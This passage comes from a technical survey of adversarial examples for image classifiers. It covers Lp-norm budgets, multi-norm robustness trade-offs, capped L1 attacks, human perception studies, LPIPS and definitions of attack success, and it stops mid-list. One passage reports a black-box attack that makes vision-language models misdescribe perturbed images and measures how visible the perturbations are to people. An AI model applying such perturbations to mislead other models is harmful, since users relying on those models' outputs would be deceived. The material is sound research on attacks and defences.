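| Closest under L-infinity: a 4 and a 9 | 121 | 34.0 | 3.82 | 0.76 |
| A 4 and its noisy copy | 784 | 116.0 | 4.8 | 0.3 |

Under L1, the noisy 4 is almost six times as far from the original as the closest pair of different digits are from each other. Under L2, it is 1.7 times as far. Under either norm, a budget large enough to include the noisy copy would also be large enough to turn some digits into others. Under L-infinity, the noisy copy is 0.3 from the original and the closest different digit, a 9, is 0.76 away, so balls of radius 0.3 around that 4 and that 9 do not overlap.

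Goodfellow explains the result by noting that turning one digit into another requires drawing or erasing strokes, which changes some pixels almost completely from black to white or from white to black. An L-infinity limit prevents an attacker from concentrating the perturbation on a few pixels in this way.

Goodfellow states several limits to this argument. He says that the best norm depends on the task, and that L-infinity is relevant mainly to recognising objects in images. He adds that L0 and L1 can do better than L-infinity in other examples, and that he mostly wants to discourage L2.

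One such example is a 4 with a single white speck added to a black part of the image. Its L-infinity distance from the original is 1, which is greater than the distance to the closest 9 in the table. Its L0 and L1 distances are also 1, but these are far below the distance to any other digit. Under L2, too, the altered 4 is closer to the original than any other digit is. The comparison also depends on MNIST's pixels being nearly black and white. Objects in colour photographs can differ by moderate changes in brightness, so the gap between harmless noise and a change of content may be narrower.

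Goodfellow calls attacks within a norm ball a toy game for basic research and warns that they do not model real attackers. He had hoped a simple defence would win this game and also work on images the game does not cover. Instead, the best defences came from training directly for the chosen ball, and their robustness did not extend beyond it.

### Robustness that does not carry over

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that robustness under two norms can be incompatible. Their example has two labels, +1 and −1, and two sources of evidence:

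- One strong feature equals the label most of the time.
- A large number d of weak features each have a tiny average shift η towards the label, hidden in noise with standard deviation 1. The shift is proportional to 1/√d.

Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.02. For the label +1, their sum is 200 on average with a standard deviation of 100, so a classifier that uses the sign of the sum is right about 98% of the time. An L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can change the sum by at most 2, which makes almost no difference. An L-infinity attacker with a budget of 0.04 can lower every feature by 0.04, which lowers the sum by 400 and moves its average from 200 to −200.

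A classifier that uses only the strong feature is instead vulnerable to the L1 attacker, who can use the whole budget of 2 to turn +1 into −1. The L-infinity attacker's change of 0.04 is too small to flip a value of 1. Tramèr and Boneh proved that, with budgets of 2η for L-infinity and 2 for L1, every classifier on these data has an error rate of at least 50% averaged over the two attacks, which is no better than always giving the same answer. They stress that real data are more complicated, so the theorem does not show that the conflict is unavoidable in practice.

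Their experiments on MNIST still showed a large conflict. The budgets were 10 for L1, 2 for L2 and 0.3 for L-infinity, and the last column counts a digit only if the network withstood all three attacks.

| Attacks used in training | Accuracy without attack | L1 | L2 | L-infinity | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 12.4% | 8.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| L-infinity | 99.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 91.1% | 6.8% |
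| L1 | 98.9% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| L2 | 98.5% | 68.0% | 71.8% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Strongest of the three for each digit | 97.2% | 62.6% | 56.0% | 71.7% | 52.4% |

If a single network could match each specialised network on that network's own norm, and the same digits were hard under every norm, the last figure would be 71.8% instead of 52.4%.

Tramèr and Boneh found a likely reason in the first layer of the L-infinity-trained network, which had learned to ignore any brightness below a threshold. Most MNIST pixels are black, and an attacker who can raise each one by at most 0.3 cannot get them past the threshold, but an L1 or L2 attacker can raise a few pixels far beyond it. Because the output does not respond to small changes below the threshold, the gradient is also hidden. Gradient-based L1 and L2 attacks therefore made the network look much more robust than gradient-free attacks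 did.

On CIFAR-10, the conflict was milder, and training against L1 attacks protected against L-infinity attacks better than the reverse. The budgets were 4/255 for L-infinity and about 7.8 for L1. Training against L-infinity attacks gave 71.0% robust accuracy under L-infinity but only 16.4% under L1. Training against L1 attacks gave 66.2% under L1 and 53.4% under L-infinity. A network trained against both kinds of attack withstood both on 61.1% of the images.

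Networks trained against L-infinity still have this weakness. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that ten networks from RobustBench lose an average of 23.5 percentage points of robust accuracy when the evaluator replaces L-infinity with the worst norm for each network. L1 is consistently the worst norm for networks trained against L-infinity. In an extreme case from the July 2026 tests by Scionis and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 network has 67.8% robust accuracy under L-infinity but 10.3% under L1.

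The next table shows some of the other CIFAR-10 networks tested with AutoAttack at the usual budgets. The first two are ResNet-18 networks from the same research group.

| Norm used in training | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 5.3% | 65.7% | 57.6% |
| L2 | 43.1% | 77.1% | 44.1% |
| L1 | 52.0% | 62.2% | 35.5% |
| L1, L2 and L-infinity | 41.3% | 58.9% | 35.5% |
| L0 | 0.2% | 7.4% | 0.0% |

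The last network came first of 20 in the study's L0 ranking but has almost no robustness under the other norms. The network trained against L2 does better in every column than the one trained against all three norms, so training against several norms does not guarantee a better result under each of them. The comparison does not show that L2 training is better in general, because the two networks differ in more than the choice of norm.

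A network trained against one norm can also resist attacks under the others. All ten of the study's ImageNet networks had been trained against L-infinity, and three ranked near the top under all four norms. One of the three kept 51.3% accuracy under L-infinity, 40.9% under L1 and 34.3% under L2. A weaker network kept 29.5%, 1.7% and 1.4% under the same three norms.

A geometric argument suggests a way to train for several norms with less computation. *Provable robustness against all adversarial ℓ_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1* (2019) considers a classifier that no perturbation in the L1 ball or the L-infinity ball can fool. Any L2 ball inside the union of these balls is also safe, but for the usual CIFAR-10 budgets the largest has a radius of only about 0.22. If the classifier is linear, all points on straight lines between the two balls are safe too. The largest L2 ball in this larger set has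 a radius of about 0.61, which exceeds the usual budget of 0.5.

Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single ℓ_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, conjectured that this holds approximately for neural networks and trained against only L1 and L-infinity attacks. They started with a trained CIFAR-10 network and made three more passes through the training images. Robust accuracy rose from 7.7% to 48.7% under L1 and from 59.8% to 68.1% under L2, but fell from 48.1% to 44.3% under L-infinity. The share of images that withstood all three attacks rose from 7.7% to 42.2%. The improvement under L2 supports the conjecture because the extra training included no L2 attacks.

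Robustness under all three norms together is still low on harder tasks. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) combines several specialised networks and chooses among them for each image. It reaches 18.23% on CIFAR-100, compared with 15.86% for the better of two earlier methods, and 39.65% on ImageNet-100, compared with 37.52%.

### L1 attacks with a cap on the largest change

An L1 budget limits the total change but allows an attacker to concentrate it on a few values. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ₁ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested whether the attacks depend on this freedom. They kept the L1 budget and added a cap on the change to any single value. The attacker then needs a perturbation with

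‖r‖₁ ≤ B, ‖r‖∞ ≤ c, and x + r a valid input.

In the main comparison, the budget B was 4 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 20 for ImageNet. The cap c ranged from 64/255 down to 2/255. The team ran L1 versions of APGD and FMN, and SLIDE, an L1 attack by Tramèr and Boneh, on six networks without adversarial training. For each of the 18 combinations of attack and network, they looked for the tightest cap that kept at least 95% of the attack's uncapped success rate.

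In all 18 cases, a cap of 32/255 or less kept at least 95% of the attack's success, which was the requirement for selecting a cap. In two cases, the cap could be as tight as 2/255. The selected caps kept a median of 97% of the attacks' success and reduced the largest change by a median of 80%. The tightness of the caps is more informative than the 97% figure, which is high partly because of the selection requirement.

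To measure how widely a perturbation is spread, the study uses its effective support,

‖r‖₁² / ‖r‖₂².

If k values change by the same amount and the rest stay the same, the effective support is k. For the three-pixel perturbation (0.3, 0, −0.4) from the first section, it is 0.49/0.25, or 1.96. At the selected caps, the effective support nearly tripled in the median case. For one APGD attack against ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a cap of 4/255 lowered the success rate from 89% to 85% of images and increased the effective support more than eightfold.

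In one control experiment, the team reran the uncapped attacks with the same total change as the successful capped ones had used. The uncapped perturbations were still far more concentrated, so the capped attacks' smaller total change did not fully explain the difference. In another, the team limited every change in the finished uncapped perturbations to 16/255. On a CIFAR-10 network, FMN then succeeded on only 3.8% of images, compared with 91.9% when the cap applied throughout its search. The attack can therefore succeed without large changes, but it has to compensate for them elsewhere.

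The percentages are based on imperfect searches. APGD's success rate against one ImageNet network rose from 63.5% without a cap to 78.75% with a cap of 32/255. A perfect attack could not do better with a cap, because every perturbation the cap allows is also allowed without it. The uncapped search evidently missed many adversarial examples, so measuring success relative to it can understate how much a cap restricts an attack.

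APGD kept 97% of its success with a cap of 32/255 against a network adversarially trained for L1 robustness, but it fell below the 95% threshold at every cap tested against two networks adversarially trained for L-infinity robustness. This fits the weakness described above. Networks trained for L-infinity robustness resist small changes to many values, so an L1 attacker gains more from large changes to a few. SLIDE fits this pattern less well, because it met the threshold against one of the same two networks with a cap of only 4/255.

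The capped images were also closer to the originals under LPIPS and DISTS, two distances that use neural networks to estimate how different two images look. The team measured this only for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. At the selected caps, the median LPIPS distance fell by 68% for APGD, 38% for FMN and 26% for SLIDE, and the median DISTS distance fell by 62%, 33% and 18%. The distances also fell when counting only images where both versions of an attack succeeded, so the reduction did not come from losing the hardest images. Shirian and colleagues did not test whether people find the capped changes harder to see.

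## Whether a small distance means that two images look alike

Researchers who set an attack budget usually assume that if the perturbation is small enough under the chosen norm, a person sees the same picture before and after. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used pixel norms in their attacks. Of those 27, a fifth assumed without evidence that the norms match human perception, half used them because earlier papers had, and the rest gave no reason.

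The assumption combines two claims, which Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, examine separately:

- Closeness is necessary for looking alike if every image that looks like the original lies within the budget.
- Closeness is sufficient for looking alike if every image within the budget looks like the original.

If images can look alike without being close, an attacker can use images that look unchanged but lie outside the budget ε, and adversarial training does not cover these images. If close images can look different, an attack can count as successful even though its image no longer looks like the original, and adversarial training may teach the network labels that people would not give. A larger ε includes more of the images that look unchanged but also more that look different, so changing ε can reduce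 one problem only by making the other worse.

### Small rotations and shifts

When a row of pixels alternates between black (0) and white (1), moving the pattern one pixel to the right changes every value by 1, which is the largest possible change under every norm. Shifting a photograph also changes the pixel values at edges and in fine textures, though the total change is smaller.

Sharif and colleagues measured how much two 32 × 32 colour photographs changed when Engstrom and colleagues slightly rotated and shifted them. A network labelled the altered dog as a cat and the altered horse as a truck, though a person still sees the same animals. In each photograph, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 colour values had changed. The L2 distance was at least 15.83, more than 30 times the usual budget of 0.5, and the L-infinity distance was at least 0.87, about 28 times the usual 8/255. No useful budget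 could include these images, because an L-infinity budget of 0.5 already lets an attacker turn every image grey. Defences built for Lp perturbations also failed against such transformations.

### Three studies with 399 people

To test sufficiency, Sharif and colleagues recruited 399 people in the United States for three online studies, one each for L0, L2 and L-infinity. Each participant labelled 25 digits or small photographs, choosing from ten labels, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The participants in each study saw one of three kinds of image:

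- unaltered images;
- ordinary adversarial examples, which an algorithm had designed to fool a network but not people;
- misleading images, which lay about as close to the originals but were meant to fool both the network and people.

An altered image can't look like the original if people give the two different labels, but it probably looks similar if they give both the same label.

For the L0 study, a member of the team edited 75 digits by hand in a photo-editing program, watching the network's output and trying to change as few pixels as possible. The edits changed 4.48% of the pixels on average, or about 35 of 784. The ordinary examples came from JSMA, the greedy L0 attack, which changed 4.90% of the pixels on average when it succeeded. For the other two studies, the team attacked 100 photographs from CIFAR-10 with gradient methods. They steered the ordinary examples towards a high score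 on SSIM, a measure of structural similarity, and the misleading ones towards a low score.

| Study | Correct labels, unaltered images | Ordinary adversarial examples | Misleading images |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, 4–5% of pixels changed (digits) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, distance 6 (photographs) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity, distance 0.1 (photographs) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The L0 result is the most extreme. By majority vote, participants got none of the hand-edited digits right, yet their average confidence was 4.19, close to the 4.47 for unaltered digits. They evidently saw most of these images as clear pictures of a different digit, so the edits had arguably changed the true label. In the two photograph studies, average confidence in the misleading images was only about 3, which suggests the pictures had become hard to recognise.

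The photograph studies used large distances. An L2 distance of 6 is 12 times the usual CIFAR-10 budget, and an L-infinity distance of 0.1 is about three times the usual one. Sharif and colleagues found no published limit for L2, so they chose 6 by experiment. They acknowledge that it may be impossible to mislead people within smaller budgets.

They also warn against concluding that the adversarial examples in earlier papers were visible. A budget may allow images that mislead people without an attack producing one, because attacks aren't designed to search for them. In their own L0 and L2 studies, ordinary adversarial examples did not significantly reduce people's accuracy. The studies are therefore evidence that these budgets don't guarantee similarity, but much weaker evidence about what an attack typically produces.

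### The point at which people notice a change

A person can label a photograph correctly and still see that something is wrong with it. Sen and colleagues therefore looked for the just noticeable difference, the smallest change that a person detects. They showed online participants photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each 299 × 299 pixels, and altered each photograph in ten ways. Participants pressed a key to strengthen the change in steps until they could just see it, and could also step back to the original. The analysis used the 42 of 68 participants who passed attention checks.

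Eight of the ten perturbations changed a chosen set of s colour values, each by the same amount a. The size of such a perturbation is

‖r‖ₚ = a × s^(1/p).

Two of these perturbations have the same size under every Lp norm if they change the same number of values and have the same a. People who judged changes by any Lp norm would therefore notice both at the same a. Testing this prediction doesn't require knowing p or the right budget.

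Lp norms did not match what people noticed, because people's sensitivity depends on where a change is and which colours it affects, and Lp norms ignore both. When the perturbation changed 288 red values scattered over the cat photograph, the median participant noticed it at a change of 62 brightness steps out of 255. When the 288 red values were around the cat's eyes, 37 steps were enough. On the panda photograph, people noticed a change to 288 scattered red values at 57.5 steps, but they noticed a change to all three colours of 96 scattered pixels, which is also 288 values, at 31 steps. Both differences were far too large to be chance.

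All the norms with a finite p also predict that people notice a change sooner when it affects more values. This was mostly true, but in the panda photograph people noticed a change to a central square at 6 steps and a change to the whole image only at 9.5. Sen and colleagues suspect that the edge of the square stood out against the black-and-white animal.

The individual norms also matched human perception poorly. Each row of the table gives the median sizes, on the 0 to 255 scale, of two perturbations that people had just begun to notice. If the norm matched perception, the two sizes in each row would be about equal.

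| Norm | Photograph | Smaller size | Larger size |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Panda | 8,928 (96 scattered pixels) | 1,068,581 (FGSM) |
| L2 | Macaw | 1,049 (PGD) | 4,402 (every value) |
| L-infinity | Cat | 12 (square of 101 × 101 pixels) | 35 (block of 8 × 12 pixels) |

Many participants never noticed a change to a single red value, even when the value changed by 128 steps, 16 times the usual L-infinity budget of 8/255.

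Sen and colleagues also rejected three alternatives to the norms: SSIM, Wasserstein distance and the distance between two images' activations in the last hidden layer of a network. On the macaw photograph, the median network distance at the point of detection was 1.8 for scattered red values and 13.6 for a PGD perturbation. The higher value for PGD is not surprising, because PGD computed its perturbation to change the output of the same network.

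Of the measures tested, L3 came closest to a constant value across the just noticeable images, though it still varied a lot. To compare measures with different scales, the team divided each distance by the original photograph's distance from a completely black image. This scaling favours measures that give every perturbation a small value relative to the image, even if those values differ by a large factor, so the ranking is weaker evidence than the rejections. The study also used only three photographs and let people compare each altered image with its original, which an inspector may not have in practice.

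### Structural similarity, Wasserstein distance and geometric transformations

SSIM dates from 2004, and its original purpose was to measure how much compression degrades an image. It compares small windows at the same position in two images, x and y, and averages the results. For each window it multiplies three factors:

- brightness: (2μₓμᵧ + C₁) / (μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)
- contrast: (2σₓσᵧ + C₂) / (σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)
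- structure: (σₓᵧ + C₃) / (σₓσᵧ + C₃)

Here μ is the average and σ the standard deviation of pixel brightness in a window, and σₓᵧ is the covariance between the two windows, which is high when the same pixels are bright in both. The small constants C prevent division by zero. Identical images score 1, and the lowest possible score is −1.

Suppose a photograph has an average brightness of 0.5 in every window, and every value rises by 0.1. SSIM's contrast and structure factors stay the same, and its brightness factor falls only to about 0.98. For a CIFAR-10 image, the same change has an L2 size of 5.5, which is 11 times the usual budget. SSIM therefore penalizes a uniform change in brightness much less than L2 does, and people also tend to find such a change minor.

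A high SSIM score is still neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. Sharif and colleagues calculated a score of only 0.36 between the horse photograph and a slightly rotated copy of it. The score was higher between pictures of two different animals (0.89) than between one of those pictures and a copy of it with added noise (0.77).

Wasserstein distance, also called earth mover's distance, treats an image as piles of earth and measures the least work needed to turn one arrangement into another. Suppose the bright pixel in a row of four, (1, 0, 0, 0), moves by one place or by three. Both changes have the same size under every Lp norm, but a Wasserstein distance based on position is 1 for the short move and 3 for the long one. A small shift of an object therefore counts as a small change. The basic form of Wasserstein distance requires both images to have the same total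 brightness.

The version that Sen and colleagues tested instead compares the images' histograms, which record how often each brightness value occurs but not where, so both moves in the example would have a distance of zero. When people first noticed a change to the cat photograph, this distance was much larger if the change covered the whole image than if it covered a small block. This is evidence against the histogram version, but it doesn't show how well a version that uses position would match what people see.

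Another approach measures the smallest geometric transformation that turns one image into the other, such as the angle of rotation or how far pixels move. Three research groups independently developed attacks that search for the smallest such transformation. Under this kind of distance, a rotated image of a dog is close to the original, but the distance is undefined if the images also differ otherwise, even by one brighter pixel.

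Measures can be combined, for example by allowing a small rotation and then a small Lp perturbation, but Sharif and colleagues point out that this does not automatically help. A test that requires an image to be close under both of two measures still excludes every lookalike that either measure excludes, and a test that requires closeness under at least one still admits every different-looking image that either admits.

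### LPIPS and attacks bounded by it

Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS), which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018, compares what a trained network computes from two images instead of comparing their pixels. Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *R-LPIPS*, give the formula as

d(x, x₀) = Σⱼ 1/(WⱼHⱼ) × Σₕ,ᵥ ‖wⱼ ⊙ (oʲₕᵥ(x) − oʲₕᵥ(x₀))‖₂²

Layer j of the network has Hⱼ rows and Wⱼ columns of positions. At row h and column v, it produces a list of activations oʲₕᵥ, one per channel. The list wⱼ has one weight per channel, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The formula squares and adds the weighted differences at each position, averages over the positions in each layer, and adds up the layers.

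Suppose one position has two channels with weights 0.5 and 2. Changing only the first activation by 1 gives a contribution of 0.5² = 0.25, while changing only the second by 1 gives 2² = 4.

LPIPS takes its activations from a network trained to label photographs, typically AlexNet, and its weights from human judgements. People saw a reference image with two distorted versions and chose the version that looked more like the reference. Training adjusts the weights so that the distances predict these choices. Because the choices compare two distortions, they do not directly show at what LPIPS value a change becomes visible.

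Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi used LPIPS in place of an Lp norm as the attacker's budget. If φ(x) is the full list of weighted activations for an image x, the attacker looks for an altered image x̃ that maximises the classifier's loss subject to

‖φ(x̃) − φ(x)‖₂ ≤ ε.

PGD can easily move an image back into an Lp ball, but the region that LPIPS allows has no such simple shape, so Laidlaw and colleagues proposed two approximate attacks:

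- Perceptual projected gradient descent (PPGD) treats both the loss and φ as linear around the current image. It takes the step that raises the loss most while keeping the estimated change in φ below a limit, and then projects the image back into the allowed region.
- The Lagrangian perceptual attack (LPA) maximises the loss minus λ × max(0, ‖φ(x̃) − φ(x)‖₂ − ε). The penalty is zero inside the budget and grows outside it, much like the penalties in Carlini and Wagner's attack.

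Laidlaw and colleagues' defence, perceptual adversarial training (PAT), trains a classifier on images altered within an LPIPS budget, to protect it against kinds of attack that the defender did not anticipate. According to Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Laidlaw and colleagues gave evidence that the LPIPS budget covers nearly all Lp-bounded and spatial attacks. They also found that LPIPS agreed well with human opinion on adversarial examples and that PAT generalised well to unforeseen attacks.

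PAT gave limited protection within the LPIPS budget itself, at least when the budget was large. Ghazanfari and colleagues tested two PAT versions of a CIFAR-10 classifier with an LPIPS budget of 0.5. One kept 26.6% accuracy under PPGD and 9.8% under LPA, while the other kept 13.1% and 2.1%.

### Fooling the distance itself

LPIPS depends on the activations of a neural network, and small perturbations can change those activations greatly. An attacker can therefore target LPIPS just as they would target a classifier. Ghazanfari and colleagues searched for perturbations with an L-infinity size of at most 0.05 that changed the activations as much as possible. For nearly all the photographs they tested, the LPIPS distance between the original and the altered image was above 0.5. They take 0.5 from Laidlaw and colleagues as the level above which people can see a difference, yet they describe these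 changes as nearly imperceptible.

Older similarity measures that use no neural network are also vulnerable. Ghildyal and Liu took 12,227 sets of a reference image and two distorted versions, using only sets where everyone asked had judged the same version closer to the reference. They then perturbed that version until the measure ranked it as less similar to the reference than the other. Standard attacks such as FGSM and PGD could reverse the ranking of every measure in the study, both traditional and learned. An attack that changes only one pixel and needs only the measure's output also worked. Perturbations computed for LPIPS could also work against other measures.

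Ghazanfari and colleagues propose an alternative, R-LPIPS, which they train adversarially. At each training step, an attack perturbs one of the distorted images to make the prediction of people's choices as wrong as possible, and training then adjusts the weights to reduce the error. R-LPIPS gave low values to the images that had fooled LPIPS. When the attack targeted R-LPIPS, the values rose but stayed well below 0.5.

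R-LPIPS partly repairs the weakness of LPIPS to attack. For distortions produced by neural networks, LPIPS matched 83.5% of human choices without an attack and 70.0% when PGD attacked one of the images with a budget of 8/255. R-LPIPS matched 83.0% and 75.2%. Across six kinds of distortion, it did better than LPIPS in 17 of 18 comparisons under L-infinity attack. For traditional distortions without an attack, however, it matched 70.9% of human choices, compared with 74.6% for LPIPS.

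Ghazanfari and colleagues also replaced LPIPS with R-LPIPS in the two perceptual attacks and ran them against PAT. The attacks reduced the better classifier's accuracy to 4.3% and 0.2%, again with a budget of 0.5. They conclude that the new distance produces stronger attacks, but the comparison may be unfair because R-LPIPS gives much smaller values than LPIPS to some perturbations, so the same budget may allow larger changes. They describe the perturbations as invisible on the basis of example images, and no participants rated them.

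A distance can also come with a mathematical guarantee. Suppose it compares features, d(x, y) = ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖₂, and the network that computes φ has layers that limit how fast the features can change. If the change in φ is never more than K times the L2 size of the perturbation, then for every perturbation r,

|d(x + r, y) − d(x, y)| ≤ K × ‖r‖₂.

With K = 1, a perturbation of L2 size 0.5 can't change the distance by more than 0.5. If one distorted image is closer to the reference than the other by more than 0.5, no such perturbation of just one of the two distorted images can reverse the ranking. The same reasoning gives certified bounds for classifiers.

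The guarantee covers only stability, so a distance that assigns zero to every pair of images would satisfy it despite being useless. The guarantee also measures the attacker's change in L2, one of the pixel norms that learned distances were meant to replace.

### What people notice in recent attacks

Two recent projects asked people to judge altered images without showing them the originals. One of them, *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), studied an attack that makes models such as GPT-6 Astra describe a picture as if it showed something else. Participants saw 25 attacked and 25 unaltered images in random order and labelled each as "perturbed" or "clean". The paper reports averages over ten groups of users.

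| L-infinity budget | Attacked images labelled "perturbed" | Unaltered images labelled "perturbed" |
|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 42% | 2% |
| 8/255 | 27.4% | 6.9% |

At 16/255, participants judged 58% of the attacked images to be unaltered, even though they were looking for perturbations. But even at 8/255, they were much more likely to suspect an attacked image than an unaltered one. At the usual budget, people therefore miss many individual perturbations, but the perturbations are still detectable as a group.

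In a second study, Zhao and colleagues showed ten people 40 images, ten from each of four attacks with the same L-infinity budget of 16/255. Participants chose the 20 that looked most perturbed. They picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another, and 30% and 32% from the other two. Because everyone had to pick exactly half the images, these percentages show how visible the attacks were relative to each other, not how often people would detect them. Still, they show that attacks with the same budget can differ greatly in visibility.

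*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) tested unrestricted adversarial examples, which have no Lp limit on the change to the pixels. The attacker may, for instance, recolour a wall, as long as people still give the image the same label and do not find it more suspicious than an ordinary photograph. The 346 participants had passed checks for colour-blindness, understanding and attention. Each rated 50 unaltered photographs and 50 images from one of six attacks, on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real").

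To test whether an attack is imperceptible, Fazlija and colleagues used an equivalence test, which requires positive evidence that the average ratings of altered and unaltered images differ by no more than 0.2 points. A conventional significance test would not have been enough, because it can miss a real difference if the study is too small.

| Attack | Method | Success against the classifier | Average rating, unaltered | Average rating, altered |
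|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | Shifts the colours of the whole image | 14.2% | 0.92 | −1.06 |
| cAdv | Recolours regions | 30.8% | 0.92 | −1.67 |
| Natural Color Fool | Recolours regions | 92.2% | 1.03 | −1.69 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion model | 45.2% | 1.00 | −1.39 |
| AdvPP | Diffusion model | 8.1% | 0.59 | −0.52 |
| ACA | Diffusion model | 42.8% | 0.72 | −1.16 |

All six attacks failed the test. AdvPP had the smallest gap, 1.1 points, which was still more than five times the permitted margin. It also made people less sure about the genuine photographs, which they rated lower than in the other experiments. Its images were the hardest to spot, but they rarely fooled the classifier. Natural Color Fool fooled the classifier most often and had the largest gap.

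The classifier had been trained to resist L-infinity attacks, and Fazlija and colleagues note that this may have forced the attacks to change images more noticeably than against an ordinary network. Participants had also read about common image modifications beforehand, so they knew what to look for. Even so, the gaps are large enough to cast serious doubt on earlier claims that such attacks are imperceptible.

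### Why papers report several measures

Human studies are slow and cost money, about £215 per attack in the SCOOTER design, so most papers rely on automatic measures. These measures can be badly wrong. When Fazlija and colleagues combined eight common measures of image quality and similarity into one score, Natural Color Fool ranked first of the six attacks, although people found its images the most obviously modified. TOPIQ was the best single measure for individual images, but its correlation with human ratings rarely exceeded 0.3 and was near zero for three of the attacks.

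Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization*, report nine measures because they consider none of them perfect. The measures belong to three families:

- Six compare each altered image with its original. They include LPIPS and a version of SSIM.
- Two, including NIQE, assess how natural the altered image looks on its own.
- One, FID, compares the statistics of the whole set of altered images with those of the originals.

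In their results, at a budget of 16/255, the attacks MI-FGSM and OPS had almost the same LPIPS distance (0.289 and 0.293). OPS scored much better on NIQE (6.75 compared with 13.08), and MI-FGSM scored much better on FID (60 compared with 143). Lower is better on both measures. A researcher who used only one of the three measures could therefore conclude that either attack was less visible, or that the two were about equally visible.

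The numbers also depend on what the attack was trying to do. Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *RAID*, built a collection of attacked images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures. They measured each image against its original:

| L-infinity budget | Average LPIPS | Average SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0.09 | 0.85 |
| 16/255 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| 32/255 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

Even at 32/255, the attacks by Eddoubi and colleagues produced an average LPIPS distance below 0.5. Ghazanfari and colleagues exceeded 0.5 with perturbations less than half as large, but their attack targeted LPIPS itself rather than the detectors. Eddoubi and colleagues do not call their perturbations imperceptible, because a low value shows only that the measured distortion is low.

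Dai and colleagues add that a fixed budget can make a weak attack look better than it is. At a budget of 16/255, plain PGD had an LPIPS distance of 0.155, the lowest of the seven basic attacks they compared, but it succeeded only 32% of the time. Stronger attacks reached the same success rate with smaller budgets, and at those budgets they scored better than PGD on the measures shown. Dai and colleagues therefore vary the budget and compare attacks at equal success rates. They did not run a study with people, which they call the natural next step.

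## When a small perturbation changes the right answer

In the digit study by Sharif and colleagues, people confidently read hand-edited digits as other digits. Most evaluations would still treat the original label as correct, so they would record a successful attack if a classifier rightly switched to the new digit, and count the classifier as robust if it wrongly kept the old one.

### Three definitions of success

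Write O(x) for the true label of an input x, and x′ for the altered input x + r. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions in use by what each one compares with the classifier's new label:

- Prediction change: the new label differs from the classifier's old label, C(x′) ≠ C(x).
- Corrupted instance: the new label differs from the true label of the original input, C(x′) ≠ O(x).
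- Error region: the new label differs from the true label of the altered input, C(x′) ≠ O(x′).

The minimal perturbation is usually defined using the prediction-change condition, and robust accuracy using the corrupted-instance condition. All three conditions are equivalent if the classifier labels the original input correctly and the perturbation does not change the true label.

The three definitions of a successful attack disagree on Shi and Ding's example of a dog turned into a cat, where the classifier's label also changes to "cat". The attack succeeds under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions, but fails under the error-region definition because the new label is correct. A classifier that never makes a mistake therefore has infinite robustness under the error-region definition, but may have low robustness under the other two.

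Measuring robustness by prediction change can also make a bad classifier look robust. Suppose the inputs are lists of random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The true label is "yes" if the first two bits are both 1, but the classifier answers "yes" only if the first 20 bits are all 1. The distance is the number of bits the attacker flips.

| Definition | Average number of flips needed |
|---|---|
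| Prediction change | about 10 |
| Corrupted instance | about 7.75 |
| Error region | about 1 |

The attacker has to flip every 0 among the 20 bits to turn the classifier's "no" into a "yes". They can produce a wrong answer by setting only the first two bits to 1, because the right answer is then "yes" and the classifier will almost certainly still answer "no". Diochnos and colleagues prove that, for rules of this kind, prediction-change robustness is about half the number of bits that the classifier checks. They also prove that error-region robustness is at most one more than the number of bits that the classifier or the true rule checks, whichever is smaller.

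They recommend the error-region definition and treat the other two as possible approximations when the true label of the altered input is unknown. This label is usually unknown, because a test set has labels only for the original images.

Some definitions are stricter. One by Suggala and colleagues, as described by Diochnos and colleagues, requires the classifier's label for the altered input to differ from the true labels of both the original and the altered input. Borji's *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) requires the true label to stay the same while the classifier gets it wrong, and sets no limit on the size of the change. If an attacker turns a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog and the classifier outputs "ship", the attack succeeds under Suggala's definition but not under Borji's.

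### The argument for a trade-off

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, distinguish two ways for a classifier to fail within a budget ε of an image that it labels correctly:

- In a sensitivity adversarial example, the classifier's label changes. The definition assumes that the true label does not.
- In an invariance adversarial example, the true label changes to another label and the classifier's label stays the same.

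The term "invariance-based adversarial example" comes from *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), by Jacobsen and colleagues, who did not limit the size of the change. Tramèr and colleagues add a limit because, without one, attacking a classifier's final label would be trivial. To attack a picture of an 8, one could choose any picture of a different digit that the classifier already mistakes for an 8.

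Their argument has five steps:

1. A classifier should give the true label to every input that has one, including inputs unlike those in the test set.
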